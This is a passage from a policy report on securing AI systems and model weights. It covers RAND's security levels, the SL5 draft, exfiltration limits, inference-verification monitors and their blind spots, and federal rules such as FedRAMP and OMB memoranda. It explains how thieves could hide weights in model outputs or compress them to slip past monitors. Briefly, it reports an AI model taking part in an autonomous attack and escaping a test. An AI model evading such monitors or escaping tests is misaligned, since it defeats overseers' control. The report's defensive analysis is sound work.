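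Attestation still depends on the manufacturer and on the approved software. A server running the approved program will pass even if that program has a flaw an attacker can exploit. Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025, the academic paper TEE.fail showed that someone who could attach a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory could extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems. The credibility of an attestation therefore depends partly on guards and locked server rooms.

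### How much pressure is the cryptography under?

Tokens, model signatures and attestations rely on public-key cryptography, as do the security keys that staff use to log in. In RSA, one of the oldest systems still in wide use, the public key includes a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Someone who finds the primes can compute the private key and forge signatures.

The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, which had been 829 bits since 2020, rose to 862 bits and then 896 in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). In both cases, an engineer used an AI coding agent to adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that many organizations with large fleets of these processors could now break 1024-bit keys.

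This matters for old equipment but not much for a developer that follows federal standards. NIST stopped approving 1024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013, and its minimum is now 2,048 bits. By NIST's ratings of key strength, breaking a 2048-bit key takes about four billion times as much work as breaking a 1024-bit one. That estimate assumes nobody finds a fundamentally better method, and the September records came mostly from running known methods more efficiently. Many newer systems use elliptic-curve keys, whose security doesn't depend on factoring.

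A large enough quantum computer would break both kinds. In August 2024, NIST finalized two signature standards designed to resist one, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, along with FIPS 203 for exchanging encryption keys. A draft transition plan from that November proposed phasing out the weaker approved RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2030 and prohibiting all of them after 2035. For national security systems, the NSA's timetable calls for software and firmware signing to use only quantum-resistant algorithms by 2030. These deadlines don't bind private developers, but *AI Data Security*, the 2025 guide from the NSA, CISA and their partners, recommends that they sign training data with quantum-resistant algorithms.

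Replacing encryption is more urgent than replacing signatures, because a spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, while a forged signature is useful only if someone still trusts the old key at the time of the forgery. Replacing a signature on a model file is easy, since the developer can sign the same file again with a new key. Signatures on tokens are somewhat harder to replace because an agent may send a token with every request, and a signature under the smallest version of FIPS 204 takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature.

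Attestation chips are likely to be the hardest to replace. The manufacturer often builds the key into the hardware, so a developer that buys servers today may have to keep trusting the old algorithm until it replaces the machines. It makes sense for developers to ask chip suppliers about this before buying.

### Marking what a model produces

NIST's main document on AI-generated content is *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a final report that surveys methods without setting requirements. It covers two main ways to mark content. Metadata attached to a file can record which tool made it and who edited it, and a signature can protect that record against tampering. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as slight changes to pixels or a statistical preference for certain words. The report finds no complete solution and favors combining methods, including detectors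 that look for signs of AI generation in unmarked content.

People can accidentally remove the metadata and watermarks that identify AI outputs. A screenshot doesn't copy an image's metadata, and many websites strip metadata from uploaded pictures. Watermarks usually last longer, but cropping, compression or deliberate editing can weaken them. Text is especially hard to watermark because a short passage has little room for a pattern, and paraphrasing can erase it. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also turn the watermark off.

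A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that a person made something. A valid signed record is better evidence of where a picture came from, but a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene. Signed records are probably most useful to organizations that want to prove their own material is authentic, such as a federal agency publishing an emergency warning.

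## What protects model weights from a foreign intelligence service?

A company can follow the ordinary federal standards carefully and still lose its model weights to a foreign intelligence service. Secure logins and narrow permissions stop many criminals, but an intelligence service can also recruit an engineer, tamper with equipment before delivery, or break in through a software flaw the vendor doesn't know about. The most detailed plans for stopping such an attacker come from researchers and industry groups, and developers don't have to follow them.

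### Why ordinary compliance falls short

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report on protecting weights from theft. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attacker. The measures at SL3 include SP 800-171, the standard that government contracts cite for sensitive information. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but not a capable state.

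Model weights are hard to protect partly because there are so many ways to steal them. Nevo and colleagues at RAND list 38, and a weakness to just one is usually enough. At least eight are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders. American intelligence agencies also believe that several foreign services can penetrate critical infrastructure. The RAND researchers conclude from this that the security requirements and resources in those industries don't reliably keep foreign states out.

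*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that none of the widely used standards it examined, including SP 800-53, was designed for training frontier models. An ordinary data center can inspect traffic as it enters and leaves, but the chips in a training cluster mostly exchange data with one another, in volumes that ordinary inspection tools may not be able to handle. Long training runs also save regular checkpoints so they can restart after a failure, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model.

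In July 2026, NIST released an initial public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239). It analyzes threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations, all of which are voluntary for private developers.

### RAND's five levels

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures | Familiar standard it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
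| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption of weights | The lowest stage of CISA's zero-trust model |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside security reviews | NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat program | SP 800-171 |
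| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers of security | FedRAMP High, for cloud services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

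The RAND report is final but has no legal force, and it states that its levels are not meant to be a standard. It estimates that a developer that made the urgent measures a priority could finish most of them in about a year, including centralizing the weights and starting an insider-threat program. The measures needed against the most capable states might take five years. The dollar figures in RAND's scale are attackers' budgets and are a poor guide to the cost of defense, which rises steeply from one level to the next.

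The more than 30 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed proposals, and a company that adopts every measure can't be sure its weights are safe.

### What Congress asked the NSA to write

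The guidance that Congress ordered from the NSA's AI Security Center in section 6601 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 must identify:

- vulnerabilities in advanced AI, especially those peculiar to protecting it from theft or sabotage by foreign states;
- parts of the supply chain, development process or product life cycle that would help an adversary advance its own AI or compromise American systems;
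- strategies for identifying threats, protecting against them, detecting attacks, responding and recovering.

The second item extends well beyond weights. It could cover chip designs, training code or a contractor that maintains the cooling system.

Section 6601 sets no deadline for the guidance. The NSA's director must publish it, but may do so at a classified level, and decides which agencies, researchers and companies should get it. There doesn't seem to be a public version yet, although a classified one could be circulating. The guides that the NSA published with CISA in 2024 and 2025 predate the law.

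The guidance won't bind developers, but the section allows the NSA to work with companies that volunteer and to provide computing resources. A private company knows little about how foreign services operate, so the guidance could still be valuable. But if the most useful parts are classified, a developer will need cleared staff to read them.

### Designs for the highest level

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible", particularly for a model connected to the internet. Two later designs try to reach SL5 by giving up most of that connection.

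*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the more detailed of the two. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse all of it. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It has in mind a company whose models do most of its AI research, because such a company would rely less on customers for revenue and could afford to disconnect.

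In this design, all the sensitive work happens on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" contain the models and the few systems that must read their weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Researchers have more freedom elsewhere on the network, where their experiments can't read the weights directly.

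Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST's control catalog, so a company that already uses the catalog can see what to add. They require dual authorization for sensitive operations on weights, and they apply the control against smuggling data out to training as well as deployment. They admit to large gaps, since they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data, or whether long-distance links between sites can withstand a state attacker.

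The other design is for running finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that use data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND says that developers could build these centers today with proven technology, but only with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and they would be a poor fit for a popular chatbot. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping.

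### What developers say they have reached

Developers' public statements are harder to compare. Anthropic says it has implemented its ASL-3 Security Standard, a level on the company's own scale. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of the companies' plans, quotes the standard's aim as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This is Anthropic's own claim, and "most attackers" could easily exclude the best intelligence services. Google DeepMind recommends security roughly equivalent to SL2 through SL4, depending on what a model can do, with SL4 for models that conduct AI research with almost no human involvement. This recommendation doesn't show what security the company has built, and AI Lab Watch complains that the plans lack the details that would make them credible.

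Anthropic has also changed what it promises. It once committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. Anthropic now argues that some protections make sense only if its competitors adopt them too, since otherwise it would fall behind less careful companies. It lists these protections, including RAND's SL4, separately as recommendations for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that if safety requires SL4 of the industry, anything less from Anthropic is insufficient by its own account. His logic is right, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's worry about competitors, which only a common requirement could remove.

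An outside report from 2025, described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, concluded that neither data centers nor AI laboratories could at the time stop a state from stealing model weights.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

The cheapest way to protect model weights is to keep fewer copies of them. A company can guard a few monitored servers much better than files scattered across backups, test machines and laptops. In a talk titled *Security*, a contributor to the SL5 draft said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own computers, though she expected this to become less common. Old checkpoints are easy to overlook because engineers keep them for recovery and may never need them again.

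Reducing the number of people with access is more contentious. Some of RAND's experts thought weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A restricted interface makes the choice less severe because it lets people get results from the weights without getting a copy of the file, but it slows their work. Under the SL5 draft, nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave, so a researcher who wants to change one line of code that reads the weights has to wait for testing and a signature.

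### How long would it take to remove the file?

Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could steal 1 terabyte of model weights in about 13 minutes. If the servers could send out only 1 terabyte a day, the theft would take at least a day. That limit averages about 93 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

A patient thief would hide the data in the model's ordinary answers, for instance by slightly changing the wording. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check for this. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server can rerun the model with the same seed and see whether the tokens match. Small differences in hardware and software sometimes change a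 token, so the check must tolerate some mismatches, and the thief can hide data only within that tolerance. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information a thief could remove by more than 99.5%.

The time needed to steal the file is its size divided by the amount the thief can send each day. The first two rows below follow an example from Rinberg and colleagues (they write "Gb", but the arithmetic works only for gigabytes). The other rows change one or two of the assumptions.

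| Situation | File size | Outgoing data per day | Share the thief can use | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing limit only | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 100% | 1 |
| Limit plus checked answers | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 0.5% | 200 |
| Checked answers, compressed weights | 250 GB | 1,000 GB | 0.5% | 50 |
| Tighter limit only | 1,000 GB | 100 GB | 100% | 10 |
| Tighter limit plus checked answers | 1,000 GB | 100 GB | 0.5% | 2,000 |

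In the third row, the thief first shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, for example by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. The stolen model would be slightly worse but would arrive 150 days sooner. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns about this tactic and describes strict upload limits as one of the most straightforward and effective defenses. A developer should therefore base its upload limit on the size of the smallest useful version of the model.

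These times also depend on the limit covering the whole site. A generous limit per server gives almost no protection if 10,000 compromised servers each leak a different ten-thousandth of the file. The thief must also have no other way to get the file out, such as a forgotten backup or an employee with a hard drive.

Checking responses works much better for large files than for small secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves the method so that a developer can test after every response without accumulating false alarms, but it reports that some attacks leaking a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, removing a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, while a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000, or a few long responses. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would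 need only the key to decrypt them.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful with almost no downside, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Which view is right probably depends on the business. A company that serves millions of customers may need to send hundreds of gigabytes a day, while one that uses a model mainly for its own research can discard the model's working notes and let only conclusions leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit built into hardware, so it still applies if an attacker controls the software.

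### Chips, staff and buildings

Limits on outgoing data don't stop someone from reading the weights in a server's memory. Confidential computing addresses this by keeping the weights encrypted there. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on its importance, although in mid-2024 they considered it too immature for production. The technology still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the isolation of the AI processor's memory depends partly on a separate, general-purpose processor, and that commercial products generally don't claim to resist physical attack. Chipmakers have to add the missing features before they finalize a design, so a developer that wants them in 2029 needs to ask for them years earlier.

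Vetting is the main defense against recruited employees. The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five tiers and has everyone fill out a private version of the government's clearance application form. For the higher tiers, the company also interviews the employee and her references. People in the top tier repeat the screening every 13 months and accept restrictions on their work after they leave. But a company can't search intelligence files for a candidate's foreign contacts, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that adequate vetting may require government help. Staff also give up a good deal of privacy, and the company will lose some candidates who refuse vetting.

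The buildings would follow parts of ICD 705, the intelligence community's construction standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. Entrances would have two interlocking doors, so nobody could slip in behind an employee. Phones and other wireless devices would stay outside, and two authorized people would have to be present whenever anyone was inside. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the racks holding the most sensitive models would need shielding that cuts the power of those signals by a factor of 10 billion.

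*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues for acting during the present construction boom because such features are much easier to include in a new building than to add later. It warns that the new data centers are not on track to resist advanced state attackers, and that many will be in countries outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable.

### Is the highest level worth the cost?

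Cost alone is a weak objection to SL5 for the largest companies, although it is a reasonable concern because SL5 calls for special buildings, new chips and a private security service. American companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on AI data centers, according to IAPS. One percent of $200 billion is $2 billion, twice the budget of the most expensive attack in RAND's scale. A developer would also only have to protect the data centers that hold its most dangerous or valuable models this way. Still, nobody will know the real price until someone builds an SL5 site.

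The damage to research is a more serious concern. Frontier developers compete on speed, and the SL5 draft makes ordinary tasks slower. It may also rule out training one model across several distant sites, because any transfer above an enclave's limit must go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the damage by keeping most experiments outside the enclaves and by having companies prepare for SL5 now but adopt it only when they need to. This is a sensible compromise for buildings and chips, which take years to put in place. It is riskier for staff habits, because a company that has never worked under such rules may struggle to adopt them in six months, possibly during a crisis.

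A start-up has far less money to cover these costs, so a universal requirement would entrench the largest firms. Nevo and colleagues avoid this problem by not specifying which models need which security level. If Congress makes weight security compulsory, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would for some developers, the harm to competition will depend on where it sets the threshold. Smaller companies might rent space in a secure facility, but they would then depend on its owner, who may be a competitor.

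Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can reduce the need to protect other models' weights. Nevo and colleagues see no value in guarding copies of a model that its developer has already published, and they count the availability of similar models as a reason to accept less security. This argument is much weaker for an unreleased model that can do things no public model can, which its developer needs to protect for as long as that lead lasts. If public models catch up in six months, a theft that takes 200 days yields nothing special, so the developer can set much looser limits on outgoing data than it would need for a secret it had to keep for ten years.

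Open models also don't remove the danger of sabotage, since a foreign service could tamper with a model that a hospital or an army relies on. A better reason to doubt heavy spending on protecting weights is that thieves have alternatives, such as distilling a model or stealing its training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal methods and proposed a separate five-level scale for protecting them.

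## What applies to civilian agencies and the companies that supply them?

Private laboratories can ignore RAND's security levels, but a civilian agency that builds its own AI needs a senior federal official to authorize the system before the agency can use it. FISMA makes the agency's head responsible for security, and Circular A-130 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires this "authorization to operate" for each information system. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, confirms that the requirement covers any AI system that an agency runs or that a company runs on its behalf.

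### How an agency authorizes its own model

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits fine-tunes an open-weight model on old claim files to summarize new ones for caseworkers. Circular A-130 requires the agency to follow NIST's Risk Management Framework.

1. **Categorize.** The agency rates the harm it would suffer if someone exposed the information, altered it or made it unavailable. Claim files contain medical records, so exposure and alteration might each rate as moderate. A day without summaries would be a nuisance, so availability might rate as low. FIPS 200 uses the highest of the three ratings, which makes this a moderate-impact system.
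2. **Select controls.** The agency starts from NIST's moderate baseline of nearly 300 controls and enhancements, then adjusts it. Because NIST's AI overlays are unfinished, the agency has to work out most of the AI-specific additions itself.
3. **Assess.** Once engineers have put the controls in place, assessors who didn't build the system check whether they work.
4. **Authorize.** A senior official reads the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse.
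5. **Monitor.** The agency keeps checking the controls and reassesses the system after significant changes.

The controls are binding, but the official can approve a system that lacks some of them if the agency records the gap and the official accepts the risk. The law therefore guarantees that a named person made the decision, but not that every safeguard works.

The last step is awkward for AI because an agency that retrains its model every month has to decide whether each new version is a significant change. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) gave agencies 270 days, until late December 2025, to update their cybersecurity policies where necessary. OMB suggested that the updates cover "continuous authorizations for AI", in which officials rely on a steady flow of evidence instead of an occasional full review.

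### What the 2025 memoranda add

In April 2025, OMB issued M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. Both are final and bind agencies, but neither covers AI in national security systems. They add fairly little on security because they leave the existing authorization process in place.

M-25-21 mainly adds a second review for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and write an impact assessment before using it. The benefits agency's model might count as high-impact if caseworkers come to rely on its summaries when they decide claims. The agency's chief AI officer can waive parts of this review, and small pilots are exempt, but systems covered by either exception still need an authorization to operate.

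The memorandum also treats model weights very differently from how a frontier developer would. Agencies must share custom models and their weights with the rest of the government unless an exception applies, such as a risk to privacy or national security. This makes sense for a model that sorts mail, since other agencies can avoid paying for the same work. But a model fine-tuned on medical records might reveal some of them, so the benefits agency would have to check for this before sharing its weights. OMB tells agencies not to assume that a model is as sensitive as its training data, while NIST's draft AI profile suggests that it generally is. An agency following both would do best to test what its model reveals.

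M-25-22 has more practical effect on suppliers. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to contracts renewed since then. Contracts must permanently prohibit suppliers from using an agency's non-public inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also be able to test the product regularly, using data the supplier can't see. OMB's memorandum doesn't address how a supplier should protect its model weights.

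The White House list of budget office memoranda still included both documents in late June 2026. The memoranda added since December 2025 included one on "unbiased AI principles", which has little to do with security, and two on agencies' systems generally, one about logging and the other about moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. The January memorandum on software attestations was the change that mattered most to suppliers' security.

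### Selling a hosted model through FedRAMP

A company that sells a hosted model runs the servers itself, so an agency can't easily inspect them. FedRAMP spares each agency from having to assess the service itself. By law, an agency must check whether a service already has FedRAMP approval and reuse the existing assessment where practical, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Roles and Responsibilities of Agencies*.

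FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" because, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, too many people had taken the old term, "authorization", to mean that the whole government had accepted a product's risks. Each agency still has to authorize its own use of a product. FedRAMP also replaced its low, moderate and high levels with Classes B, C and D, and added Class A for newcomers that plan to move up.

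Companies can get certified by two routes. The older one, Rev5, applies NIST's control catalog and usually requires an agency to sponsor the company. The newer one, 20x, doesn't require a sponsor and replaces much of the written description with Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of results that the company must demonstrate. For example, to show that its accounts are secure, a company might write a program that searches its login system each day for accounts without strong authentication. An independent assessor reviews the evidence, and the company keeps reporting after certification.

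FedRAMP's 20x program left its pilot phase when FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June. The rules are final and become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. No law requires an AI company to seek certification, but one that doesn't will find it hard to sell a hosted service to civilian agencies.

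#### Login requirements

Under 20x, a provider must use secure passwordless login "when feasible", and otherwise strong passwords with phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) links this one requirement to 17 controls and enhancements in NIST's catalog. Providers must also limit each user or device to the resources it needs, grant permissions only when needed, and lock down privileged accounts that show suspicious activity.

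The requirement for accounts that don't belong to people is much vaguer. Providers must use "appropriately secure" authentication for them and persistently review it. This rule would presumably cover an AI agent's account, but FedRAMP doesn't specify how long the agent's credentials may last or whether they must name the person who delegated the work.

Rev5 is more explicit about people. FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication* calls for phishing-resistant multifactor login for both ordinary and privileged accounts, and ties login methods to NIST's identity levels. It also has providers label the accounts of contractors and foreign nationals in their own workforce, but not those of customers.

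#### Which AI services have approval

In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began prioritizing chatbots for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service had to offer single sign-on and role-based access, keep customers' data separate, and have either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first on the list. OpenAI planned to finish by early November, and FedRAMP lists the service as certified from January 9, 2026.

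The main AI services had the following statuses by November, according to FedRAMP's listings and *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026).

| Service | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Full 20x certification, Class C; the first company to get one |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | 20x pilot certification, Class C |
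| Google's Gemini for Government | 20x pilot certification, Class B; also approved at the High level under Rev5 |
| Anthropic's service | In the 20x process, not yet certified |

Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* describes Google's second approval, which covers Gemini as part of the company's wider cloud. A developer can therefore supply agencies through a certified cloud or with its own certification. In November, FedRAMP counted 557 certified services of all kinds, 37 of them certified through 20x.

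Certification applies to a particular version of a service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that the web product for agencies supports only chat, and that programs must send their requests to a designated government address. Agency staff who sign up for the ordinary commercial product aren't using the certified version.

Certification also does not establish that a model behaves well. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to the certified service in August 2026. Only weeks earlier, one of OpenAI's advanced models had taken part in an autonomous attack. The two events are compatible because FedRAMP assesses the service that handles agencies' data. The research cluster where a model escapes a test is probably outside that assessment unless it is connected to the service.

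#### How much is a certification worth?

The harshest recent criticism concerns the older process. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, reported that FedRAMP approved a large Microsoft cloud product even though its reviewers couldn't vouch for the product's security. For years, Microsoft had failed to fully explain how it protected sensitive information moving between servers. Tony Sager, a computer scientist who spent more than three decades at the NSA, called the result "security theater".

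Supporters of 20x can reasonably say that they are trying to fix this. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a report from an industry participant in the pilot, describes the old approach as manual and tied to one point in time, so it couldn't keep up with constantly changing cloud services. A current automated check of every account is better evidence than a description written last year.

But an automated check tests only what its programmer wrote it to test. A company could show that every employee account has a security key and overlook an old service account that can read everything. Someone has to look for what the checks miss, and FedRAMP (2026) reports that assessors in the pilot's second phase were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be. On either route, providers also hire and pay their own assessors. 20x probably gives agencies more current information, but it would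 have stopped the Microsoft approval only if FedRAMP had been willing to refuse a product that agencies already used.

### The rise and fall of the software attestation

FedRAMP covers cloud services. For software more broadly, the government tried relying on signed promises from suppliers. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and federal agencies installed it. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which directed NIST to identify secure development practices and OMB to make agencies buy only from suppliers that followed them.

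OMB did this in September 2022 with M-22-18, a binding memorandum that it amended in 2023. CISA then wrote a common form, which it released in March 2024. A company's chief executive, or someone the chief executive authorized, signed to confirm that the company:

- built its software in secure environments, with separated systems, multifactor login and logging;
- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy;
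- kept records of where components came from;
- used automated tools or similar processes to find vulnerabilities, and had a way to receive reports of them.

The supplier assessed itself, although it could submit an independent assessment instead. Knowingly signing a false form could lead to prosecution or a suit for defrauding the government. The form wasn't specific to AI and didn't mention model weights. Still, it was one of the few civilian requirements that covered the environment where a company made its product.

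OMB's M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), rescinded the requirement on January 23, 2026. The new memorandum is also binding, but it leaves most choices to each agency. Agencies must keep an inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that fit their own risks. They may keep using the form, and they may also require a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. For a cloud service, the list should describe the system actually running.

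OMB mainly argued that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". It also said the policy ignored insecure hardware and distracted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs. The main argument has some merit, because a company could sign the form without anyone checking its answers. Contractors had also faced some uncertainty over the attestation, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

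The case for the form was that it gave every agency the same minimum. *Software De-Simplified*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a standardized way to evaluate the government's software suppliers. Without it, a supplier with ten federal customers may get ten questionnaires. A small agency with two security specialists may ask for very little, and attackers can look for the agency that asked least. The executive's signature also had some value even without an inspection, since people tend to check a statement more carefully when they could be prosecuted for it.

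OMB calls the old process "unproven" but offers no evidence that it failed, and the process's defenders can't point to an attack it prevented. The requirement was fully in force for less than two years, so both sides have little evidence. Keeping the common form and auditing a sample of the answers would have addressed the complaint about paperwork better than letting each agency choose.

The decision is also in tension with FedRAMP's new rules, which bar agencies from asking certified cloud services for extra security information unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. A company that hosts its model therefore faces a single set of federal requirements, while one that delivers software for agencies to install may face different requirements at each agency.

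### GSA's proposed AI clause

GSA is trying to standardize some AI terms in its contracts. On March 6, 2026, it proposed a clause for the Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog of pre-negotiated contracts from which many agencies buy. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to include the clause in contracts for AI capabilities. The draft covered the origin of AI systems, data use, intellectual property and changes to products, and would have overridden a seller's own commercial terms on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

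GSA first allowed two weeks for comments. After an outcry from contractors, it extended the deadline to April 3 and put off the clause to a later update of the Schedule, as reported in GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

GSA issued a revised version on June 17 that applies only to large language models and whose new title refers to safeguarding data within them. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) found that GSA had retreated from demanding a license to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA also added protection for trade secrets and a chance for contractors to fix problems before it ends a contract for cause.

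The clause would also apply to companies that don't sell models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes it as applying to contractors that process government data through a large language model, so it could cover a consulting firm that pastes an agency's records into a chatbot. M-25-22 leaves out AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own convenience, and the clause would cover some of that use.

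Industry groups were still filing objections and suggestions in August, including the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). GSA doesn't appear to have finalized the clause since, so it isn't binding yet. An agency can still write similar terms into its own contracts, and M-25-22 already requires the ban on training with agency data.

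### The same model, on the agency's servers or in the cloud

For the benefits agency's claim summaries, a developer might offer the same model in two ways. The agency could license the weights and run them on its own servers, or pay for a hosted service with a Class C certification.

| Task | On the agency's own servers | As a certified cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Categorize the system | Agency | Agency, for its whole system, including its use of the service |
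| Secure the servers and the weights on them | Agency, using NIST's moderate baseline | Provider, under FedRAMP's rules |
| Test the safeguards | Agency's assessors | Independent assessor for the service; agency for its own settings and connections |
| Control caseworkers' logins | Agency | Agency, which must also review the provider's configuration guide and adjust the settings |
| Control administrators' logins | Agency | Provider for its engineers; agency for its own administrators |
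| Sign the authorization to operate | Agency official | Agency official, who reuses the FedRAMP evidence; the agency sends FedRAMP a copy of the letter |
| Check how the developer builds its software | Agency decides what to ask for, such as the old attestation form | Agency relies on the FedRAMP evidence unless it can justify asking for more |
| Keep claim files out of commercial training | Agency controls the files; the contract must still ban it | Provider, under the same contract ban |
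| Monitor security | Agency | Provider reports on the service; agency watches its own use and should review the reports |
| Review the use as high-impact AI, if it qualifies | Agency | Agency |

A cloud service saves the agency a lot of work on servers, but the agency still decides how to use it. FedRAMP (2026) requires the agency to authorize its use of the service even when every part of the hosted service is certified. This is sensible, because a certification can't show whether the agency has given 5,000 people access to files that only 50 of them need.

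If the agency ran the model on its own servers, a thief could take the developer's weights as well as the agency's claim files, so the developer would have to trust the agency's security. A developer with a valuable unreleased model might refuse to hand over the weights for that reason. With an open-weight model, the weights are already public, but the agency may have no supplier to question about how the model was made. It would have to judge the model files from their signatures, any published records and its own tests.

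If the agency runs the model itself, it can keep the version it tested until it has checked the next one. A hosted provider may replace the model on its own schedule, and the new version might summarize medical evidence differently. OMB encourages but does not require agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before an update and restore the old version if the new one falls short. An agency that leaves these terms out of its contract may not learn of a change until its caseworkers notice it.

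## What applies to defense and intelligence contractors?

Companies that handle sensitive military information have to meet security requirements, and a certification program now checks whether they do. The requirements protect the government's information on contractors' computers and don't mention model weights. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, Congress told the Defense Department to fill that gap. A year later, the department doesn't appear to have published the AI security policy or the contract rules that the act calls for.

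### What Congress ordered in sections 1512 and 1513

Section 1512 is binding on the department itself. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and put into effect a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must address seven threats:

- serialization attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in a saved model file so that it runs when a user loads the model;
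- tampering with a model;
- leaks of data;
- prompt injection;
- model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model, often from its answers;
- jailbreaks;
- attacks through the supply chain.

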